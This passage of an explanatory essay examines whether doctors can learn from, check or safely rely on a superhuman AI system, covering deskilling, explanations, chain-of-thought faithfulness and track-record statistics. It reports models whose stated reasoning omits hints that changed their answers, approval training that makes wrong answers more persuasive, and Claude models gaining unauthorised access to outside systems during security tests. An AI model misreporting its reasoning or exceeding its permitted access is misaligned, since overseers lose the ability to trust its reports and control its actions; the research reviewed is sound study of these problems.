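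There seems to be no published trial that tests whether a language model can teach experts something new to their field. Research on chess tutors comes close. *StudentSim* (2026) trained tutors using feedback from a simulated student, and competitive players rated the tutors' responses for accuracy, guidance and personalisation. Those ratings may reflect good teaching, but the researchers did not measure whether anyone played better afterwards.

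### What resists teaching

Some knowledge may be hard to teach because there is too much of it. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that the hospital's system chooses the better treatment for 85% of patients and doctors for 80%. If five concepts explain the whole difference, each one improves the treatment of 1 patient in 100, and doctors could learn all five in a few weeks. But if the difference comes from 5,000 small patterns, each one helps 1 patient in 100,000. A doctor could work for decades without meeting a patient whom a given pattern would help, so learning each one would hardly be worth the time.

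Nobody knows which of these is closer to the truth for most systems. The AlphaZero study can't settle the question, because it covered only concepts that a short list of weights could capture, and its filters discarded nearly all of the candidates. It shows that some of AlphaZero's knowledge can be taught as individual concepts, but not what share of its advantage over grandmasters those concepts explain.

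Even a concept small enough to learn can be taught badly. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai (2020) tested explanations of simple two-player games. People learned more from explanations within a "cognitive window", roughly those that took less mental effort to use than working out the answer unaided. People given explanations outside this window did significantly worse than those who had studied alone. A hospital that required doctors to study long explanations before using its system could therefore make them worse at choosing treatments.

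If Chris Olah is right that models' concepts get clearer up to about human level and then turn alien, the concepts themselves may also be hard for people to learn. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* describes this conjecture as a curve of how easy models are to understand. The curve starts high because the simplest models are short weighted sums that anyone can read. It dips for somewhat more powerful models, which can't represent the concepts they need and rely on muddled substitutes. Olah's evidence that the curve then rises was that InceptionV1, a newer image classifier, was easier to interpret than the older AlexNet.

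The rising part of the curve has some support, but the fall is mostly a guess. Filan doubts even the evidence for the rise, because what looks like a human concept in an image classifier may turn out to be something else when researchers examine how the network computes it. Clear concepts can also be hard to extract, as neuroscientists can't identify people's concepts from the brain's wiring even though people find their own concepts easy to understand. Evan Hubinger, who wrote the account of Olah's views, suspects that the fall would disappear if people had AI systems to help them interpret other systems. Such help might let researchers audit a model, but doctors would still be relying on the systems that did the interpreting.

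Chess offers a partial test. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, examined a network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50–65% accuracy in the deeper layers that drive its best play. Accuracy also fell by 10 to 20 percentage points in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting squares. They take this as a sign that the network had memorised familiar patterns.

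This fits Olah's conjecture only loosely, because it compares layers within one network rather than networks of increasing strength. A concept may also still be present in a form that a simple detection method misses. The grandmaster study suggests that the boundary is gradual. AlphaZero is well past human level, yet it contains many human concepts and some new ones that grandmasters could partly learn. It may also contain concepts that nobody could learn, but the study could not have found them because it kept only teachable ones.

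### Relying without learning

People who use a system without learning from it may also lose skills they already had. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that started using AI to point out possible growths at the end of 2021. Doctors there still did some colonoscopies without it, so the researchers could compare unaided examinations from the three months before AI was introduced with those from the three months after.

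Before the change, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. Afterwards, the figure was 145 of 648, or 22.4%. The difference of 6 percentage points was statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. It remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

This result is worrying, but it doesn't prove that the AI caused the decline. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, and something else may have changed at the same time, such as the workload or the mix of patients. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have become less attentive whenever the AI was off, which would be easier to reverse. The comparison also covers only unaided examinations, so it doesn't show that patients were worse off overall.

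Go players had the opposite experience with AI, perhaps because they studied with it between games and then had to play without it. They therefore kept practising the skill and found out whether they had learned anything. The colonoscopy software, by contrast, marked growths while the doctor was still looking. A hospital could do something similar to the Go players by having doctors record their own choice before seeing the system's, and by reviewing the disagreements later. This would take time, and nobody has shown that it would work as well for treatment decisions as it has for Go.

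Loss of skill would also distort the comparison between doctors and the system. If doctors who rely on the system drop from choosing the better treatment for 80% of patients to 75%, the system's advantage grows from 5 points to 10 even though the system hasn't improved. A hospital that looked only at the gap would conclude that it should rely on the system more. It would also have fewer doctors able to notice when the system was wrong.

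## Do a system's explanations show people when to trust it?

Doctors who haven't learned what information the hospital's system has might still judge each recommendation by its explanation. They would follow the system when the explanation makes sense and use their own judgement when it doesn't. This works only if explanations produce appropriate reliance, meaning that doctors accept correct recommendations and reject wrong ones. If doctors can't check the recommendation itself, the explanation also has to be faithful, meaning that it describes what actually produced the recommendation.

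### Transparent models and unusual apartments

Explanations should be easiest to use when the model is simple and people can see exactly how it works. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model used either two features, floor area and number of bathrooms, or eight. Participants saw either its prediction alone or also the weight of each feature. For ordinary apartments, everyone saw the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

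People who saw the two-feature model with its weights were the best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed it no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature black box, although they would have been more accurate on average if they had copied its predictions. One of the apartments had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its prediction was much too high. People who could see this weight corrected the mistake less than people who couldn't.

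The researchers suspected that people who were busy with the model's weights overlooked the apartment's unusual layout. In a later experiment, participants estimated each price before they saw the model, and those with a transparent model corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts in the earlier experiments. In another, a note pointed out the unusual layout, and the gap between transparent and opaque models almost disappeared. So transparency did harm mainly by drawing attention away from the apartment. The participants were laypeople with a minute or two per apartment, whereas the researchers who found the asthma problem in the pneumonia model were experts with time to study it, so these experiments don't show that such study is useless.

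A flawed explanation can also make people reject a good decision. Concept bottleneck models first label concepts in the input, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then use those labels to make a prediction. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) reports that mistakes in the labels may lead people to reject correct predictions, and that letting people fix the labels may reduce this. The effect was small and came from an exploratory analysis.

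### When persuasion looks like understanding

Many early studies found that people made better decisions when an AI system explained its advice. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) examined eight of these results and found that in every one, the AI alone was more accurate than people alone or people working with the AI. In one study, people alone identified fake hotel reviews 51% of the time, the AI alone 87%, and the two together 75%. When the AI is that much better, anything that makes people agree with it more often will raise their scores, even an explanation with no content.

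A rise in correct choices can be misleading, as the earlier invented figures for the hospital show. The doctor and the system disagreed about 290 patients in 1,000, and the system was right about 170 of them. Doctors who settled each disagreement by tossing a coin chose correctly for 825 of the 1,000. Suppose that explanations persuade doctors to side with the system in 80% of disagreements, whether it is right or wrong. They will then choose correctly for 840 patients, although they have become no better at telling good recommendations from bad ones. If they accepted 80% of the system's right answers in these disagreements but only 40% of its wrong ones, they would choose correctly for 888. To tell these cases apart, the hospital has to measure how often doctors accept right recommendations and, separately, how often they accept wrong ones.

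Bansal and colleagues tested whether explanations show people when to trust an AI, using 1,626 participants and an AI about as accurate as they were. The participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Some saw the AI's answer and how confident it was, while others also saw an explanation, such as the most influential phrases in the review. On the beer reviews, people working alone scored 82% and the AI scored 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence scored 89%, and those who also saw an explanation scored 88%.

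The explanations made no significant difference to accuracy on any of the three tasks. They tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. The book reviews were a partial exception. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes on that task unaided, and may have learned to be more careful with its advice.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments. They measured each difference with Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Explanations made no significant difference.

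People and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One group of researchers gave people advice from an AI that was 73% accurate on each of two tasks. On bird photos, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. On fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, still below the AI's 73%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to overrule the AI. If so, doctors will be least able to judge an AI's recommendations where it most outperforms them.

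### Explanations that people can check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps people decide to the extent that it lets them verify the system's answer, but that most explanations instead describe how the system reached it.

One of their examples is a maze. The AI says there is a way through, and the person has to decide whether that is true. Without an explanation, the person has to trust the AI or solve the maze. If the AI highlights a route, the person can trace it and will notice if it crosses a wall. This can help even if the AI is worse at mazes than the person. An explanation helps less if the AI says there is no way through, because no single route can show that.

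Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies. In five, the explanation let people check the AI's answer, and in all five the people and the AI together did better than either alone. In the other 24, the explanation didn't let people check the answer, and the two together did better than either alone in only three. In those three, they also did better when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, without an explanation. This pattern is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance would be, because Fok and Weld sorted the explanations themselves after the results were published.

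They also argue that an explanation's faithfulness is largely irrelevant to these individual decisions. This seems right when people can check the answer. A valid route shows that the maze has a solution even if the AI guessed "yes" and found the route afterwards. In the hospital case, the system might warn that the doctor's preferred drug is dangerous for someone with this patient's kidney function. The doctor can look up the test result and the dosing guide, and the warning is useful whether or not it influenced the recommendation.

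An explanation that sodium contributed 12% to the recommendation gives the doctor nothing similar to look up. The hospital usually can't check which treatment is better for a particular patient, so most explanations of its system's recommendations will be of this kind. Doctors then have to judge from the stated reasons whether the system is likely to be right, and they can't do that if those aren't its real reasons.

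### Explanations from language models

Most of these experiments used highlighted words, lists of important features or short notes written by experts as explanations. Language models can write a fluent explanation of almost any answer, including a wrong one, and researchers have since tested how such explanations affect people's reliance on the models.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions with a language model's answers. Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. Links to sources made them agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones, although 189 of the 308 never opened a link. People also agreed with fewer wrong answers when the explanations contradicted themselves (70%, compared with 83% when they did not). One such explanation said that more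 than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and South America's as about 430 million. This fits Fok and Weld's diagnosis, since readers can check a contradiction or a source. But a source helps only if it supports the answer, and according to *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), citations can increase trust even when their support is weak.

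Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, had 162 people check answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about endangered animals. On average, 70% of the answers were right. One group had the full article, another had three relevant passages, and a third had a language model's explanation. The groups' overall accuracy did not differ significantly, and people with explanations took 25 seconds per answer, compared with 46 for those with the full article. But people with explanations accepted 86.5% of the answers. From the averages in the paper, they must have accepted about 60% of the wrong answers, while people with the full article accepted about 26%. The researchers had told the model to justify each answer, so this is evidence about one-sided explanations. Explanations from a model asked to look for mistakes might have helped people more.

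*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) used exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry that were mostly too hard for its participants. Half of the AI's answers were wrong. Some participants saw the reasoning the model wrote before answering, while others saw a summary of that reasoning, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it.

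| Study | What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| | Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| | Sources | 73% | 68% |
| | Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |
| Irons and colleagues (calculated from averages) | Full article | 91% | 26% |
| | Relevant passages | 84% | 19% |
| | Explanation | 98% | 60% |
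| Palod and colleagues | Nothing | 60% | 54% |
| | Model's reasoning | 75% | 54% |
| | Summary of the reasoning | 66% | 51% |
| | Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% |
| | Arguments on both sides | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that a model's reasoning makes people accept its answers whether or not they are correct. But in their data, the reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by 15 percentage points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. Acceptance of wrong answers fell most, from 54% to 47%, when people saw arguments for and against an answer. That drop could easily be chance, because each group had only 25 people, who together made about 100 judgements of wrong answers.

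The most encouraging result comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026). Participants answered LSAT questions with help from an AI that was right 60% of the time. Those who saw only the AI's answers scored 48.5%, while those who also saw a language model's explanations scored 72.5%. The explanations helped people correct 47.5% of the AI's mistakes instead of 27.5%, though that still left more than half uncorrected. On visual puzzles, explanations made no significant difference. They probably helped more on the LSAT because each explanation is an argument about a short text, which readers can check for themselves. Each group had only 20 people, and no group answered the LSAT questions without AI, so we can't tell how well participants would have done alone.

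An update by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People working with AI still did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35), though only 171 of the 1,955 results included a score for the AI alone. This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. Vaccaro and colleagues call this finding exploratory. It is also hard to interpret, because these gains would rise whether explanations helped people spot the AI's mistakes or merely persuaded them to follow a system that performs better than they do.

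Designers can also try to make people more cautious. *PaperTrail* (2026) cites an experiment in which highlighting uncertain words or withholding the direct answer made people rely less on wrong answers. But these measures often took extra time and did not reliably improve appropriate reliance, because people can become more cautious about right answers too.

Language models have somewhat changed how well explanations show people when to trust a system. Their explanations can help a great deal when readers have something to compare them with. Otherwise, they often make readers more willing to accept an answer without making them much better at judging it.

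### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

Language models often write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The model's internal computation produces both the reasoning and the answer, and something that never appears in the text may have influenced the answer, even though the text looks like a record of how the model reached it.

Researchers can test for this by planting a hint:

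1. They ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. They ask it again and add a hint that points to a different answer.
3. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the change.
4. They read the model's reasoning to see whether it mentions the hint.

*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) used a hint in which the user suggested an answer and added "but I'm not sure." The researchers collected cases where the model was wrong without the hint and right with it, and where its reasoning never mentioned the suggestion. They discarded only three cases because the reasoning did mention it. In the cases they kept, a reader would see what looked like an independent solution.

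This test can't show that a given explanation is faithful, because researchers can only look for the influence they planted. Models also change some answers by chance, so researchers have to allow for switches that would have happened anyway. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes another kind of test, in which researchers changed the model's reasoning instead of the question. They cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it, then checked whether the final answer changed. If the answer stays the same after someone breaks a crucial step, the model probably didn't depend on that step.

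In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used planted hints to test reasoning models, which developers train to think at length before they answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's did 39%. In another study, *Lie to Me*, DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If hospital systems behaved similarly, their explanations would tend to omit the shortcuts that usually work, such as the word "portable" on an X-ray. Doctors most need to know about these shortcuts because they fail when conditions change.

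Explanations can be unfaithful even without artificial hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions in models' answers to ordinary questions. For example, a model might answer "yes" both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked the reverse, with a plausible argument each time. The arguments can't both be right, so something other than the stated argument probably produced at least one of the answers. Reasoning models contradicted themselves less often than other models, but they still did.

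In 2025, Anthropic researchers found a clear case of a model's explanation not matching how it reached its answer. They examined the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum, while another computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Combining the two results gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done this, it described the method taught in schools of adding the 6 and the 9, writing down the 5 and carrying the 1.

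This explanation describes a correct way to add, and anyone who checks it will get 95, but the model didn't add that way. The explanation could therefore mislead someone who wants to know when the model will go wrong. People who carry digits sometimes forget to carry and end up 10 too low. A model that combines a rough estimate with a last digit might make different mistakes, on different sums.

### Where faithfulness stands in late 2026

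Written reasoning is more informative when the model needs it to reach its answer. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) tested eleven models with disguised hints, such as an arithmetic expression that the model had to work out to find the suggested answer. If a model can't do this silently, it has to write out the steps, and a reader can see that it used the hint. The models also tended to write out steps they didn't need to, unless they were told to hide something. The researchers suspect that this tendency comes from training, in which case different training might remove it.

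Other researchers look inside the model for influences that the text omits. According to *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), one study trained simple classifiers on models' internal numbers to predict whether a model would use a planted hint. These classifiers did as well as a language model that read the complete reasoning, even when applied before any of it was written, and did better when applied after it was finished. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) turn a model's internal activity into words at each step and train a classifier to find where the written reasoning becomes unfaithful.

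These methods might help experts audit a system. But a doctor would still have to rely on the auditing tool, which raises the regress objection again. The tools also have weaknesses. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* found that one kind of detection fails where models are wrong, which is where doctors need it most.

As of late 2026, it is therefore sensible to treat a model's stated reasoning as useful but incomplete evidence. The doctor should take it seriously if the reasoning includes a bad reason, such as a reading from a faulty sensor, but learns much less if it includes only good ones, because it may have left out the reason that mattered.

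### Answers trained to win approval

Explanations can also become more convincing without becoming more accurate. Developers often have people compare or rate a language model's answers, then train the model to produce more of the kinds the raters prefer. If the raters can't always tell whether an answer is right, this training can reinforce wrong answers whose errors they miss, as well as right answers.

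In a hypothetical example, raters approve 90% of right answers, 60% of well-argued wrong answers and 20% of obviously wrong answers. If a model can't solve a problem, training on approval will push it towards well-argued wrong answers, even if it has no intention to deceive, because raters approve them three times as often as obviously wrong ones.

In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues provided the first experimental evidence that training models on people's approval can make people more likely to accept wrong answers. They had people judge models' answers to reading questions and programming problems within a few minutes. After the training, people approved more of the answers, but the answers were correct no more often than before. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 points on the programming problems.

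Later studies have confirmed that language models' arguments can persuade people to accept wrong answers, as Irons and colleagues found. But Irons and colleagues did not compare models before and after training on approval, so they can't say how much that training adds to the persuasiveness. Palod and colleagues suspect that such training makes one-sided explanations so convincing, but they did not test this either.

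The danger is greatest when a model's judgement is better than people's. Raters can usually tell whether a model has added two numbers correctly, but not whether it has chosen the better of two treatments. The less they can check the answer, the more their approval depends on how good the explanation sounds. Researchers are studying how to get a model to report the information it has instead of what people will accept, a problem known as eliciting latent knowledge.

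### Feeling that one understands

These results are a serious problem for one version of the understanding-first view, in which doctors read the explanation and use the system once they feel they understand it, because that feeling is poor evidence that they do.

In an experiment with 27 people, Cohen and colleagues found that seeing an AI's explanation made participants more confident in their answers but no more accurate than seeing the AI's answer did. Participants got 37.0% of visual puzzles right on their own, 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and 48.8% after they saw its explanation. Their confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, hardly changed when they saw the answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 when they saw the explanation.

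Palod and colleagues asked participants whether what they had read helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. People said yes 83% of the time for the one-sided arguments, the highest rate, and 56.5% of the time for the model's own reasoning. Yet the one-sided arguments couldn't be a record of how the AI reached its answer, because a different model had written them afterward.

Even experts can misread explanations or trust them too much. MIT Technology Review's *Why asking an AI to explain itself can make things worse* (2020) describes an experiment in which 11 AI professionals at Microsoft used popular tools that draw charts of what a model has learned. The charts sometimes helped them find missing data. But some couldn't say what the charts showed, and many were too confident in them, even when the researchers had altered the charts to make no sense. A survey of about 200 machine-learning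 professionals found similar confusion. Some people made up stories to explain the oddities they saw.

A hospital that asks doctors to sign a form saying they understand a recommendation will therefore learn little from the signatures. It might even choose a worse system because that system's explanations are more satisfying.

### Predicting the system's decisions and errors

People who think understanding must come before reliance can reply that these experiments discredit only the feeling of understanding. In their view, someone who understands a system should be able to predict what it will do and where it will go wrong, and a hospital can test this. A persuasive but false explanation should fail such a test, because people who believe it will make wrong predictions.

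In the hospital case, doctors might study the system's explanations for a few weeks. The hospital would then show them the charts of new patients, hide the system's recommendations and ask them:

- What will the system recommend for this patient?
- If the patient's sodium were normal, would the recommendation change?
- When the system disagrees with you about a patient, which of you is right?

The hospital can mark answers to the first two questions without knowing which treatment is better, because it can run the system to check them. It can also make as many altered charts as it likes, provided that they describe patients who could exist. But it has to compare the scores with what a doctor could achieve by guessing. In the earlier invented figures, the doctor and the system agree on 710 of every 1,000 patients, so a doctor who knows nothing about the system can score 71% by assuming that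 it always agrees with them. Only a score above 71% suggests that the doctor has any understanding of the system.

The question about disagreements matters most for the patient. The system is right in 170 of the 290 disagreements, so a doctor who always sides with it is right in 59% of those cases. A doctor who picks the right side 70% of the time will choose correctly for about 883 patients in 1,000, compared with 850 for one who always defers. A doctor who scores below 59% should defer every time, however well they feel they understand the system.

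That question is also much harder to mark, because the hospital rarely learns which treatment would have been better for a particular patient. It would need about 100 disagreements where the right answer is known to distinguish a score of 70% from one of 59% with even moderate reliability. At the usual rate of disagreement, that would take nearly 350 patients. The hospital could use cases that later tests settled, or test doctors on the parts of a recommendation that can be verified, such as the diagnosis.

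The hospital can't skip this question and rely on the easier ones. In the apartment experiments, the people who were best at predicting the simple model's output were no better at noticing its large mistake on a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The test should therefore include unusual patients, and it should measure how well people predict the system's errors separately from how well they predict its decisions.

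The test should also include a comparison group of doctors who study only a list of the system's past failures. They might learn to predict some errors, such as those on images from portable machines, without reading any explanations. If doctors who study the explanations do no better than this group, the explanations have added nothing, and the doctors' apparent understanding is knowledge of the system's track record. The results would also be less informative if the system could recognise the test and behave differently in it.

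Nobody should expect high scores on every question. A doctor who could predict all of a superhuman system's decisions would no longer need it, and professional Go players are still far from predicting all of a Go system's moves after a decade of study. Doctors could more realistically learn some of the conditions under which the system fails, then overrule it in those conditions and follow it elsewhere. For most patients, though, they would still be acting on recommendations whose reasons they could not judge.

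## How much can a track record prove?

If doctors can't judge the reasons for most of the system's recommendations, the hospital has to use the system's past results to decide where to rely on it. Those results prove more when they cover more cases and when new patients resemble the earlier ones. A record can show that the system is right more often than doctors long before it can show that the system won't do something disastrous.

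### What a clean record rules out

Suppose the hospital is worried about one kind of failure, a recommendation that kills a patient who would otherwise have lived. Engineers have run the system on n cases and found no such failure. If the chance of failure in each case is p, and the cases are independent and representative of future patients, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean record, statisticians usually set this chance at 5%:

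(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

If a system has handled n cases without a failure, a hospital can be fairly confident that the true failure rate is below 3/n, because a higher rate would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. After 300 cases without a failure, that limit is 1 in 100. The hospital would need about 30,000 such cases to support a rate below 1 in 10,000, and about 3 million to support a rate below 1 in a million. At 1,000 relevant patients a year, the first would take 30 years and the second 3,000. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so a hospital that found one in its first 30,000 cases would need about 17,000 more without a failure to support a rate below 1 in 10,000.

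### Software that must almost never fail

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA used similar arithmetic to argue that testing can't show that software is safe enough to control an aircraft or a nuclear reactor. The usual standard for such software was a chance of failure between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion on a mission of one to ten hours. A system that just met the strictest standard, 1 in a billion over ten hours, would run for about 10 billion hours, or 1.1 million years, on average before it failed. Engineers testing 10,000 copies at once would still wait 114 years to see a failure.

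One possible shortcut is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In a program from an earlier experiment, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the standard, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

Engineers can also have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority answer, much as a hospital might consult three AI systems. If each version fails once in a million inputs, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But when researchers ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independent versions would. In very reliable systems, joint failures are too rare for testing to reveal. If they happen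 once in 10 million hours, a century of testing will probably show none, and engineers who assume independence may think the system is hundreds of times safer than it is.

Butler and Finelli make an exception for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a day and engineers can test it on each input in a tenth of a second, it could reach the same standard after about 16 months of testing. The hospital could also test its system quickly, since software can run through old charts much faster than patients arrive. But 16 months of testing at ten cases a second would require more than 400 million cases, and somebody would have to know the right answer to each.

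Ashmore (2014) is somewhat more hopeful, arguing in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, finds that there are scientific grounds for claiming only relatively modest levels of reliability. Such levels are enough for many comparisons with doctors, who choose the worse treatment for 20% of patients in the invented figures used so far, but not for a system that could kill thousands of people at once.

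### Patients the record doesn't cover

Even a large and representative sample can miss a rare danger. Suppose the system's advice is fatal for patients with a condition that occurs once in 100,000 cases. A test of 10,000 cases has about a 90% chance of including no such patients (0.99999^10,000 ≈ 0.905). If a national health service then uses the system on 2 million patients a year, about 20 of them will die each year. Testers would need about 300,000 representative cases for a 95% chance of including at least one patient with the condition.

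Testers can do better by deliberately looking for unusual patients, but they can only look for the kinds they think of. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) describes how NarxCare, a tool that scores the risk of drug misuse, wrongly flagged a patient for seeking drugs from several sources. The patient's pets had prescriptions, and the records listed them under the patient's name.

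More cases don't help if they come from the wrong conditions. The European rocket Ariane 5 reused navigation software that had worked on Ariane 4. About 37 seconds into its first flight, the rocket veered off course and destroyed itself. Its flight path had produced a number related to horizontal speed that was larger than 32,767, the highest value the software had space to store. A thousand more successful flights of Ariane 4 would have lowered the 3/n limit without making Ariane 5 any safer.

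Conditions can also change after a system has built its track record. Durán gives the example of face-recognition software that worked well until people began wearing masks during the COVID-19 pandemic. That change was obvious because anyone could see the masks. In a hospital, the change might be a new laboratory machine or a different mix of patients referred by local doctors, and it might go unnoticed until the system's results got worse.

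### Outcomes that come late or never

Some results take so long to arrive that the system they measure is no longer in use. If the hospital judges cancer treatments by five-year survival and the developer updates the system every six months, the newest complete results will be for a version ten updates old. The hospital could refuse the updates, but its patients would miss any improvements. It could use an earlier sign of success, such as a shrinking tumour, but it would then need evidence that the sign predicts survival. The Swedish mammography trial had the same difficulty, since its main outcome was cancers that doctors found only after a clear screening.

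Other outcomes cannot be observed because people followed the advice. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (Levy, 2024) gives the example of a mechanic who recommends new brake pads. If the new pads work well, the mechanic is evidently good at fitting them, but the driver has learned little about whether the old ones needed replacing. When a patient recovers after an operation that the system recommended, nobody sees whether the patient would have recovered without it. Levy adds that experts may not agree on what counts as success, as when economists accused epidemiologists of ignoring the indirect harms of COVID lockdowns.

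Randomly choosing whether to follow the doctor or the system can fill this gap, but the trial may have to be very large. With the invented figures, if the hospital could find out which treatment was better for each patient, 1,000 patients would usually be enough to show that the system beats the doctor. In practice, the hospital sees only who recovers. If 70% of patients recover on the treatment that is better for them and 60% on the other, following the system whenever it disagrees with the doctor raises the recovery rate in those cases from 64.1% to 65.9%. A trial would need about 12,000 disagreements in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Collecting them would take one hospital more than 80 years, or 100 hospitals about ten months.

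Records also leave out failures that nobody finds. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which a model might have had internet access. In August, it found a fourth incident in a set of transcripts the scan had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

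Most of the 481 million runs probably gave the model no chance to break into anything, so the overall rate of about one incident in 120 million runs would be misleading. The rate in the original 141,000 runs, where there were three incidents, is one in 47,000. That is closer to what a company would want to know before giving a similar model internet access for similar work. Even that rate may not apply elsewhere, because all four incidents came from one outside partner's tests with the same kind of setup mistake.

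### Following the early leaders

Luck can also mislead a hospital choosing among several systems. Suppose 20 companies each offer a system that chooses the right treatment 80% of the time, and the hospital tests each one on 50 patients whose correct treatment is known. There is about a 63% chance that at least one system will score 90% or more. The hospital might buy that system in the mistaken belief that it is better than the others. Testing it on new patients would probably expose the mistake.

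In *Track Records*, Huang shows that luck can do lasting damage even if everyone sees everyone else's record and scores it correctly. Huang simulated scientists who estimate how often a biased coin lands heads. In each of 100 rounds, every scientist tosses the coin once and predicts the next toss. Some reason from the evidence more accurately than others. In one version, they learn only from their own tosses. In another, they also move their beliefs towards the average belief of the scientists who have predicted best so far.

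The scientists who learned from the best predictors ended up less accurate on average than those who worked alone. In the early rounds, some had good records only because they were lucky, and the others copied their mistaken beliefs. After that, everyone believed nearly the same thing, so their records hardly differed and no longer showed who was best. For example, someone who thinks the coin lands heads 70% of the time will predict about as well as someone who thinks 72%.

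It helped most to have the scientists ignore each other's records for the first 50 rounds, after which using the records greatly improved their accuracy. Having half of them choose whom to listen to at random also helped, but less. These are simple simulations, and Huang notes that a similar model in which scientists learn slowly whom to trust gave more optimistic results. But the advice is sensible for hospitals, which should be reluctant to copy each other's choice of system after only a few early successes.

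Huang also discusses an earlier model by Zollman, in which researchers compare two options and stop trying the one that looks worse. If they are unlucky at first, they may abandon the better option and never find out that it was better. In the model, this happens more often when researchers share results widely. Doctors who always follow the system could similarly stop producing evidence about the treatments it rejects.

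### Is past success enough?

Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, argues that past success alone can't justify scientists in believing that a deep learning model (a neural network with many layers) is reliable. Developers can train several models that do equally well on test data but behave very differently in use. Real data may also contain so many kinds of unusual cases that a test set covering the common cases still misses most of the unusual ones. Because the models are opaque, scientists usually can't inspect them to find out which will work in new conditions.

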